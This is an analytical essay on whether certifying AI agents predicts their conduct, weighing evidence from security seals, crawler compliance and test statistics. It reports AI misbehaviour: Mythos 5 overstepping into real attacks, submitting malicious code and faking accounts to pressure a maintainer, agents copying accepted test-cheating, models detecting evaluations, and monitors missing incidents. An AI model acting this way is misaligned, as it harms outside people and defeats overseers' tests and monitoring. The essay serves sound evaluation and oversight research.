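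A hotel deciding whether to accept an agent's booking only needs to know how certified agents behave compared with uncertified ones, regardless of whether selection or treatment explains the difference. A government deciding whether to make certification compulsory needs to know the treatment effect. If every agent had to apply, the certifier could no longer attract an unusually bad set of applicants, and the scheme would have to work by improving agents or by keeping bad ones out.

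Being certified can also cause harm. In *Clubbing Seals* (2014), Van Goethem, Piessens and colleagues studied security seals, which companies award to websites after scanning them for weaknesses. Van Goethem (2015) explains that attackers can use such seals to find websites with known weaknesses without touching the sites. For instance, if a seal disappears after a failed scan, an attacker only has to watch for sites that have lost theirs. A registry that announces "suspended: failed prompt-injection test" before Roomwren has repaired its agent would create the same risk. The registry could instead report the suspension at once and withhold the technical reason until after the repair.

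The scans behind those seals were not very thorough either. Softpedia's *Known vulnerabilities were missed by the scanners* reports that the researchers tested nine certified websites by hand and found high-risk weaknesses in less than eight hours. Unlike most of the automated scanners, the testers could register for an account, log in and notice when a price in a shopping cart made no sense. Because the test included no uncertified sites, it shows that a certified site could have serious faults, but not that it was more likely to have them than an uncertified one.

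### Factories that improved

The record is better for ISO 14001, an international standard for managing an organisation's effect on the environment. It is a useful comparison because, like ISO/IEC 42001, it is voluntary and has outside auditors check procedures rather than products.

In *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*, Toffel studied thousands of American manufacturing facilities and found that the standard attracted companies whose environmental performance was already superior, and that adopting it led to further improvement. Earlier evaluations of voluntary programmes without independent verification had found neither effect, so Toffel suggests that verification may explain the difference. BBBOnLine's results fit that explanation, since its evaluators examined applicants in more detail than TRUSTe did.

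Because the facilities chose whether to join, the finding about treatment depends on how well the study separated the effect of the standard from other differences between members and non-members. A company that hires a new environmental manager might seek certification and cut its pollution in the same year, but it would probably have cut the pollution without the certificate. Researchers also disagree about selection. Some have found no sign that certified organisations start out cleaner, and think that suppliers use the certificate to show distant customers that they are working on the problem. Very dirty facilities may also join in the hope that a certificate will reduce public pressure and inspections.

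Certification can be useful through selection alone, even if it changes nobody's behaviour. *The Informational Role of Voluntary Certification*, published in the *American Economic Review*, examined Mexico's Clean Industry Program, in which companies could volunteer for environmental certification. The paper found that patterns of compliance and certification across industries fit a model in which voluntary certification helps regulators target inspections. If clean factories come forward to be certified, inspectors can spend more of their time on the rest.

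A hotel could do something similar by accepting certified agents without a deposit and asking uncertified ones for one. But this works only if the careful agents are the ones that seek certification. With a seal like TRUSTe's, the hotel would be relaxing its checks on the less careful agents.

The factories in both programmes, like those in the Gujarat experiment, also faced pressure from regulators, so similar certificates may change AI agents' behaviour less.

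### What studies of crawlers measure

Crawlers and page fetchers resemble AI agents more closely because they are software that acts on other people's websites. They also leave a record in a website's logs, which the site can check for bots that broke the rules in its robots.txt file.

In 2025 a team at Duke University ran an experiment on traffic to the university's websites. Over 40 days they changed the instructions in the robots.txt file and watched how 130 self-identified bots and many anonymous ones responded. The rules ranged from a request to wait between visits to a ban on the entire site. Bots were less likely to obey the stricter rules, and some types, including the crawlers that supply AI search engines, rarely checked the file.

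The result for stricter rules is particularly relevant to certification, because obeying an easy rule is weak evidence that a bot will obey one that goes against its operator's interests. A request to slow down barely affects a bot's work, and a bot that visits once an hour will satisfy it without reading it. A complete ban stops the bot from doing its job.

TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots for access, has tracked the same problem on its customers' sites. Its *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that 13.26% of AI bots' requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, about four times the earlier rate. The trade publication Digiday reported that the figure had reached 30% by the fourth quarter.

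The latest figures, for the first half of 2026, cover page fetchers, which load a page when someone asks an AI assistant a question. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot* reports that about 15% of identified fetchers reached pages that European sites had told them to avoid. The 15% figure measures something different from the earlier percentages, so it doesn't show that compliance improved. A few bots accounted for most of the problem. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot each reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named them in their rules.

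A certificate based on ChatGPT-User's 2025 record would also have been misleading within months. In the Duke experiment, the bot obeyed the complete ban every time. PPC Land (2026) reports that on 9 December 2025 OpenAI deleted from its documentation the statement that the bot complies with robots.txt. OpenAI now says the rules may not apply, because a person asked for the page. The two sets of figures come from different websites and methods, so they can't show that the change in policy caused the change in conduct.

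Companies disagree about whether this counts as misconduct. Perplexity made the same argument in its dispute with Cloudflare, while Anthropic says that all three of its bots respect robots.txt. TollBit counts any request for a forbidden page as a bypass, regardless of the operator's policy. A certifier would have to choose a definition of misconduct before comparing bots, because a bot might pass under one definition and fail under the other.

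A low count of rule violations can also mislead, because it may only mean that few sites have heard of the bot and written a rule against it. According to PPC Land, only 9% of European sites have a rule against Anthropic's fetcher, Claude-User, compared with 26% of North American ones.

Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index* reports much higher compliance, with bots following robots.txt 98.5% of the time across more than 5,000 websites. Much of the difference may arise because Known Agents counts all kinds of bots, including long-established search engine crawlers, while TollBit concentrates on AI bots. Both companies also have a commercial interest in the question, since TollBit's paywall is more attractive if robots.txt fails and Known Agents offers a tool that writes robots.txt files automatically. The websites they sampled differ too. Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder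 by AI bot scraping, report finds* puts TollBit's sample at 3,906 publishers, only 456 of them European, and quotes a researcher who thinks the mix of publishers may have affected TollBit's regional results.

None of these figures compares verified bots with unverified ones. The Duke team and TollBit grouped bots mainly by declared identity or by type, but a bot can declare a name without being certified. The least honest traffic may not carry a bot's name, as Cloudflare alleged of some of Perplexity's traffic.

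A researcher could make a better comparison from existing records by taking the bots that had Verified status in Cloudflare's BotBase on 1 January, finding unverified bots of the same type, and counting how often each group broke the same websites' rules over the next six months. The study would have to follow the January group because Cloudflare removes some bots that misbehave. Suppose 10 of 100 Verified bots break the rules and Cloudflare removes 8 of them by June. The June list would then contain 2 offenders among 92 bots, or about 2%, compared with 10% of the original group. That list would be a good guide for a website choosing which bots to admit in June, but it would greatly exaggerate how well Cloudflare had judged the bots in January.

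### What exists for AI agents

*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) found that between a fifth and a quarter of websites refuse an AI agent that declares itself, largely because of rules set by a few intermediaries. These websites let in Anthropic's verified fetcher, which shows that a verified identity can benefit an operator commercially. The study measured how websites treat agents, not which agents deserve access. If a conduct certificate gave the same access, the operators that websites most often turn away would have the most to gain from it, so the certifier would have to be strict enough to reject the bad ones.

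*Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) comes closer to measuring quality. It scanned agent "skills", packages of instructions and code that people add to their agents, from two online registries. The 100 most popular skills on Skills.sh had almost no critical problems, while across all of clawhub.ai, some detectors for critical problems flagged as many as 10.9% of skills. The paper notes that the two registries are hard to compare because it did not scan all of Skills.sh. Popular skills might look better than average in any registry, and popularity isn't certification. Even among the popular skills, up to 9% had weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, such as careless handling of passwords.

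Records of harm are also becoming available. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) assembled 244 verified incidents involving AI agents, first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Its procedure excluded some false alarms, such as a headline blaming an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, which the broadcaster investigated and attributed to human error. Removing incidents caused by a vendor's own infrastructure or a malicious owner left 199.

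A count of how many of those 199 agents held a certificate at the time would be hard to interpret. If certified agents did 1% of all agents' work and behaved exactly like the rest, about two of the incidents should involve them. There would be a 14% chance of finding none, so finding none would be weak evidence that certified agents are safer. Nobody appears to have published certified agents' actual share of the work. Reporting could also distort the count, because journalists are more likely to write about a mistake by a large company's agent than one by Roomwren's.

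A direct comparison would need many more certified agents than probably exist now. If 10% of uncertified agents and 5% of certified ones caused a serious complaint in a year, a study would need about 430 agents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. AIUC-1 launched only in 2025, so reaching that number may take several years. Researchers could get results sooner by measuring something more common than serious complaints, such as whether an agent holds several rooms when a traveller asks for one.

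Insurers know which agents lead to claims, but their data may not show whether certified agents behave better. AIUC's insurance becomes available through certification, so its carriers may have few uncertified agents for comparison. Insurers also see only the harm that leads to a claim.

A certifier with a waiting list could run a much better study. It could choose at random which applicants to examine first, then have testers pose as travellers and send the same booking requests to three groups: agents it has already processed, agents still waiting, and similar agents whose operators never applied. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of certification, because all their operators applied and were examined in random order. The first group would have to include applicants that failed, since dropping them would make certification look more effective than it was. Comparing the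 waiting agents with those that never applied would show whether careful or careless operators are more likely to apply.

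## Can tests before certification predict an agent's later conduct?

Until someone runs a direct comparison, a hotel has to judge a certified agent mostly by the tests it passed to get certified. Even when testing conditions are ideal, an agent with a perfect score can still fail surprisingly often later, and tests of AI agents are rarely close to ideal.

### What a clean result shows

Imagine that testers send Roomwren's booking agent 5,000 requests drawn at random from real use, and it handles every one properly. If the agent fails with probability *p* each time, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, known as the 95% upper bound, is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

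(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures at that rate in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% | 72,000 |
| 900 | 0.33% | 3,300 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 600 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The agent's true failure rate may be well below the bound, but 5,000 trials can easily miss a rare fault. An agent that fails once in 10,000 bookings has a 61% chance of getting through all 5,000 trials without a failure, and it will still fail about 100 times in a million bookings. That rate might be acceptable if a failure means misspelling a guest's name, but not if it means sending a passport number to a stranger.

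### Where the assumptions fail

Certification tests differ from real use by design. Testers concentrate on attacks because attacks can do the most damage, so 4,900 of the 5,000 trials might contain hidden instructions and only 100 might be ordinary requests. If the agent passes them all, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.06% for attacks but about 3% for ordinary requests. Nearly all of a million real bookings would be ordinary, so the agent could mishandle up to 30,000 of them. Reserving eleven rooms for an undecided traveller is one such failure, since it can happen without an attacker.

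The trials are also unlikely to be independent. A set of 5,000 prompts may contain only 100 ideas, each in 50 different wordings. If the agent responds to every wording of an idea in the same way, the testers have really run 100 trials, and the bound is 3%. Usually the wordings will be only partly related. Statisticians describe this with a number called the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 0 when results within a group are unrelated and 1 when they are always the same. For *n* trials in groups of *m*, the effective number of trials is roughly

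*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

With ρ at 0.5, the 5,000 prompts are worth about 196 independent ones, and the bound rises to 1.5%.

An average failure rate is also of little use against someone who can choose the input. If 0.06% of attacks succeed against an agent, an attacker who tries 5,000 unrelated ones has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. The attacker can then reuse it on every traveller, and it may work nearly every time. Testers would learn more by adapting their attacks as they go and recording the effort needed to break the agent, such as two days' work by an expert, than by reporting the share of attacks that failed.

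Repairs cause another problem if testers reuse their tests, because an agent can pass without becoming much safer. Say there are 4,000 possible tricks, and 200 of them, or 5%, work on Roomwren's agent. The testers try 400 and find 20 that work, and Roomwren blocks exactly those 20. When the testers repeat the same 400 tricks, the agent passes, and the formula gives an upper bound of 0.75%. But 180 of the 3,600 untried tricks still work, which is 5%, the same rate as before the repair. A better repair might have removed the weakness behind the 20 failures and blocked many of the other tricks too. The agent would pass the old tests after either repair, so testers need new tests to tell the repairs apart.

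A clean result on a new test is less convincing if the operator can keep retesting until the agent passes. An agent with a failure rate right at the bound has a 5% chance of a clean result in any one round, but about a 23% chance of at least one in five rounds. A buyer therefore needs to know how many rounds the operator ran as well as the result of the last one.

### The same task, run 43 times

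The same model can also behave differently when it repeats a task. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced models, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's own model, Claude Mythos 5, did so in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it.

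If Mythos 5 oversteps in 21% of runs, a certifier that ran the challenge once would have a 79% chance of seeing nothing wrong. That chance would fall to about half after three runs and below 5% only after 13. Even with 43 runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. The rate doesn't apply to ordinary customers, because AISI had switched on internet access and the tests ran without Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards.

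Certifiers with a limited budget have to choose between testing more scenarios and repeating the ones they have. New scenarios are better at finding faults that appear only in particular situations, while repeats catch intermittent faults. A reasonable compromise would be to run most scenarios once and repeat those in which a failure would do the most harm. Certifiers should then report the number of runs in which the agent behaved properly, because an agent that handles a scenario correctly 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of doing so ten times in a row.

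### Models that suspect a test

Test results may also mislead if the model detects that it is being tested. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model acts as its developers intend), according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. In the worst case, it would behave perfectly whenever it suspected a test and normally the rest of the time. If it suspected 96% of 5,000 tests, only the other 200 clean results would be evidence of its normal conduct, and the upper bound on its failure rate would rise from 0.06% to 1.5%.

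Anthropic measures something closer to behaviour, namely whether awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. Its investigators score this after using tools that read the model's internal activity. In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that this happened in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, but objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the choices changed, or by how much. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that awareness of tests may be more common than the company believes.

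AISI's replay of the July incident provides a different kind of evidence. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) stopped the recorded run just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary from which the model would resume work. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet connection was real. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with software simulating everything outside it so that nobody could be harmed.

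With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more than half the time, when the researchers asked it separately, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it attacked as often as before, and it attacked in every observed sample even with all 16 additions. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested seven models this way, and six frequently attacked in situations where the models said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. Opus 5.5 was the exception, but the researchers think this may be partly because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested. They excluded an eighth model, GPT-6 Astra, because it suspected a simulation too often for them to trust its results.

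The 96% finding and the replay don't contradict each other, because they concern different models and questions. The replay was a simulation, and Mythos 5 may not have believed the added information. Together they support only the limited conclusion that an examiner can't assume a model will believe a test is real, or that it would behave well if it did. Neither finding shows how much a certified agent's conduct in tests differs from its conduct with customers.

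A model's suspicion that it is being tested could bias the results in either direction. A model that thinks someone is checking its alignment may behave better than usual, while one that thinks it is in a hacking exercise with invented targets may do things it wouldn't do to real people. Outside tests, a model can also mistake real targets for invented ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

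Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model believes it is in a simulation. If Roomwren's agent sends a passport number to a fake hotel, the certifier should count this against the agent even if it had guessed that the hotel was fake. The certifier should give a pass less weight if the agent had made the same guess.

What Mythos 5 said differed from what it did, which also makes questionnaires a poor substitute for tests of behaviour. Roomwren's agent might correctly say that reserving eleven rooms for one traveller is unacceptable, then reserve them an hour later during a difficult booking.

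Disguising a test is difficult. In April 2026 AISI reported that an open-source agent in one of its sandboxes (closed test environments) had identified the institute by name, despite countermeasures, and inferred the identity of a human operator. Tests of booking agents are easier to disguise, because a certifier can open an ordinary customer account and pay for real rooms. It could also send the same requests through an obviously artificial website. If the agent misbehaved equally often on both, recognizing a test would probably have little effect on how it handles that kind of request.

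### What company does to an agent

Examiners who test an agent by itself can also miss faults that appear only when it works with others. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents (model sessions, each counted once per round) to see whether cheating spreads among them. Every agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would always fail. Vaid told them not to bypass the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Cheating included writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass it.

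Most of the agents used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, the agents could read a shared record of one another's submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Part of the difference in cheating between lone agents and teams came from the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. That sentence led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat, though they had seen no teammate do so. But when Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record, adding the first one still raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%.

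Catching a cheat only partly prevented other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then read the record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents where no agent's work was marked as accepted, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

A certificate based on testing this model alone would have described how it worked alone fairly well, but how it worked in a team very badly. Roomwren could face a similar problem if it ran hundreds of copies of its agent that all read a log of earlier bookings. One copy might hold four rooms for an undecided traveller, and the log would record four successful reservations. Other copies might then treat the entry as a precedent.

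It is unknown how likely this is for booking agents. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and the researcher planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The effect also faded in some settings. Agents that stayed in the same conversation after seeing an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a second problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39% versus 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

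Results varied greatly by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it could see a cheat that had been accepted. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A certifier therefore shouldn't assume that because one model resists the influence of cheating teammates, the same developer's other models will too.

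Testing an agent with every possible partner would be impractical, since even ten agents can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Planting a bad example takes much less work, because the "teammate" can be a few lines in a log. A certifier could run each important scenario three times: once with no record, once with a record of honest work, and once with a record in which the system had accepted a violation. The certificate's scope should then name the shared records and other agents that the tests included.

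Examiners could also check how an operator's system handles the first violation. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single unlabelled cheat in the record led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. A warning from an honest agent cut this to 12, and a second warning cut it to 2. But once the system had marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated despite warnings. Roomwren should therefore not log a booking as successful until it has checked that the agent kept to its limits.

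### The missing study

All these problems make it hard to predict an agent's conduct from its test results, so researchers need to follow agents into service. The randomised waiting list would show whether certification improves agents. A study of whether certified agents cause fewer incidents than similar uncertified ones could work like this:

1. Enrol every agent that a scheme certifies over six months, and match each with an uncertified agent that does the same job with a similar model, similar access and a similar number of bookings. Keep every agent in its original group, even if it later loses or gains a certificate.
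2. Define the outcomes before collecting any data. They might include a passport number sent to the wrong recipient, a charge above the agreed limit, and more than two unpaid reservations for one traveller.
3. Count how often each agent is used. An agent with ten incidents in a million bookings has a better record than one with two in 10,000.
4. Look for incidents in the same way in both groups, using hotels' complaints and test bookings. The people who judge them shouldn't know which agents are certified.
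5. Publish the result whatever it is, along with the number of agents that dropped out.

If serious incidents are rarer than in the earlier example, which needed about 430 agents per group, the study would have to be much larger. Suppose that 2% of uncertified agents and 1% of certified ones have an incident in a year. For the same 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the 5% significance level, the number of agents needed in each group is

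*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99] / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The expected number of agents with an incident is about 46 in the uncertified group and 23 in the certified group.

The study would need more agents if some operators run many of them, because agents that share instructions and tools tend to fail together. With ten agents per operator, each group would need about 4,400 agents at an intraclass correlation of 0.1 and nearly 8,600 at 0.3.

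A single registry may have too few agents to detect a difference in incident rates. If BotBase contained 600 comparable bots and half of them were Verified, a study of them all would have only about a 17% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1%. It could reliably detect only a much larger difference, such as a fall from 10% to 4%. Several registries and certifiers would probably have to pool their records, which would require them to agree on what counts as an incident.

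A study would need fewer agents if it measured a more common outcome. If 20% of uncertified agents and 10% of certified ones held more than two rooms for an undecided traveller, about 200 agents per group would be enough to detect the difference. But holding too many rooms may not predict whether an agent leaks passport numbers, so the study couldn't show whether certified agents leak them less often.

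Even a successful study would leave considerable uncertainty. If it found incidents among 46 uncertified agents and 23 certified ones, the best estimate would be that certified agents were half as likely to have an incident. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 17% to about 70% less likely. An insurer would want more data before deciding how much to discount its premiums.

The same study could test whether an agent's examination score predicts its incidents, but it should include agents that failed. If every agent scored between 97% and 100%, the scores would hardly vary, and even a good test might seem to predict nothing.

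Testers would also have to record their predictions before the incidents happened. In its replay, AISI reproduced an attack that Mythos 5 had already attempted in reality. Simulations can therefore reproduce real misconduct, but the researchers knew what they were looking for. Järviniemi and colleagues have tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios that measure whether a model attacks people outside its task. Researchers could rank the models by those results now and compare the ranking with each model's number of incidents per million uses over the following year.

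### Counting incidents after certification

Existing records could provide some evidence sooner. Public incident reports are the easiest to obtain, but they lack usage figures and depend on someone noticing the harm and being willing to report it. If a scheme required certified operators to report every incident and uncertified operators had no such duty, certified agents could look worse just because their operators reported more of their incidents.

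Comparing two independent sources can help estimate how many incidents nobody reported. Suppose hotels complain about 40 incidents, Roomwren's monitoring finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The monitoring found 12 of the hotels' 40, or 30%. If it finds 30% of all incidents, there were about 100. The two lists together contain 58, so about 42 are missing from both. The estimate will be too low if the same obvious incidents tend to appear on both lists.

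Insurance claims are better documented because the claimant must prove a loss before the insurer pays. However, claims may arrive months after the event, and they exclude losses smaller than the policy's excess, which the operator pays itself. An operator might also settle a claim privately to protect its premium. A fall in claims after certification could therefore mean that agents had improved, or only that insurers had raised the excess.

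Production monitoring, which checks what an agent does in live use, can cover far more events than either. It also avoids the main weakness of the 3/*n* bound, because the trials are real bookings. If Roomwren's agent completed 100,000 bookings without an incident, the upper bound would be 0.003%, provided that the agent hadn't changed, the bookings were independent and the monitor missed nothing. If the monitor caught only 60% of incidents, the bound would rise to 0.005%.

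Monitors miss some misconduct. AISI tests its automated monitor for cheating against examples that people identified by hand, and treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. When Anthropic first looked for cases in which its models had broken into real systems, it searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

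A difference in monitoring can reverse a comparison between certified and uncertified agents. If each group causes 100 incidents, but monitors catch 90% of those in the certified group and 45% in the other, the certified agents will appear to cause twice as many. Researchers can correct for this by planting known violations in both groups and measuring how many the monitors catch.

False alarms are a separate problem. If a million bookings include 100 real incidents, a monitor that catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless bookings will raise about 10,000 alarms, fewer than 1% of them real. Someone has to review the alarms before they count against an agent.

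Monitoring may also become less reliable as models improve. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that allow models to be monitored are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Visible reasoning can also mislead a monitor. After one of its own incidents, Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified.

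This is another reason to prefer records of what an agent did. AISI discovered its July incident because its security team noticed unusual data transfers, without having to interpret a model's reasoning. For Roomwren, the equivalent would be a count of unpaid reservations, late cancellations and messages containing passport numbers, preferably checked against the hotels' records.

The certifier could agree in advance on how many late cancellations in a month would trigger a fresh examination. If Roomwren makes 5,000 bookings a month and normally cancels one in 1,000 at the last minute, the certifier should expect about five late cancellations a month. It could order an examination after any month with 11 or more. If the agent's behaviour stayed the same and the cancellations were independent, this rule would cause a false alarm about once every six years. If the cancellation rate tripled,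 there would be an 88% chance that the first month's count would trigger an examination.
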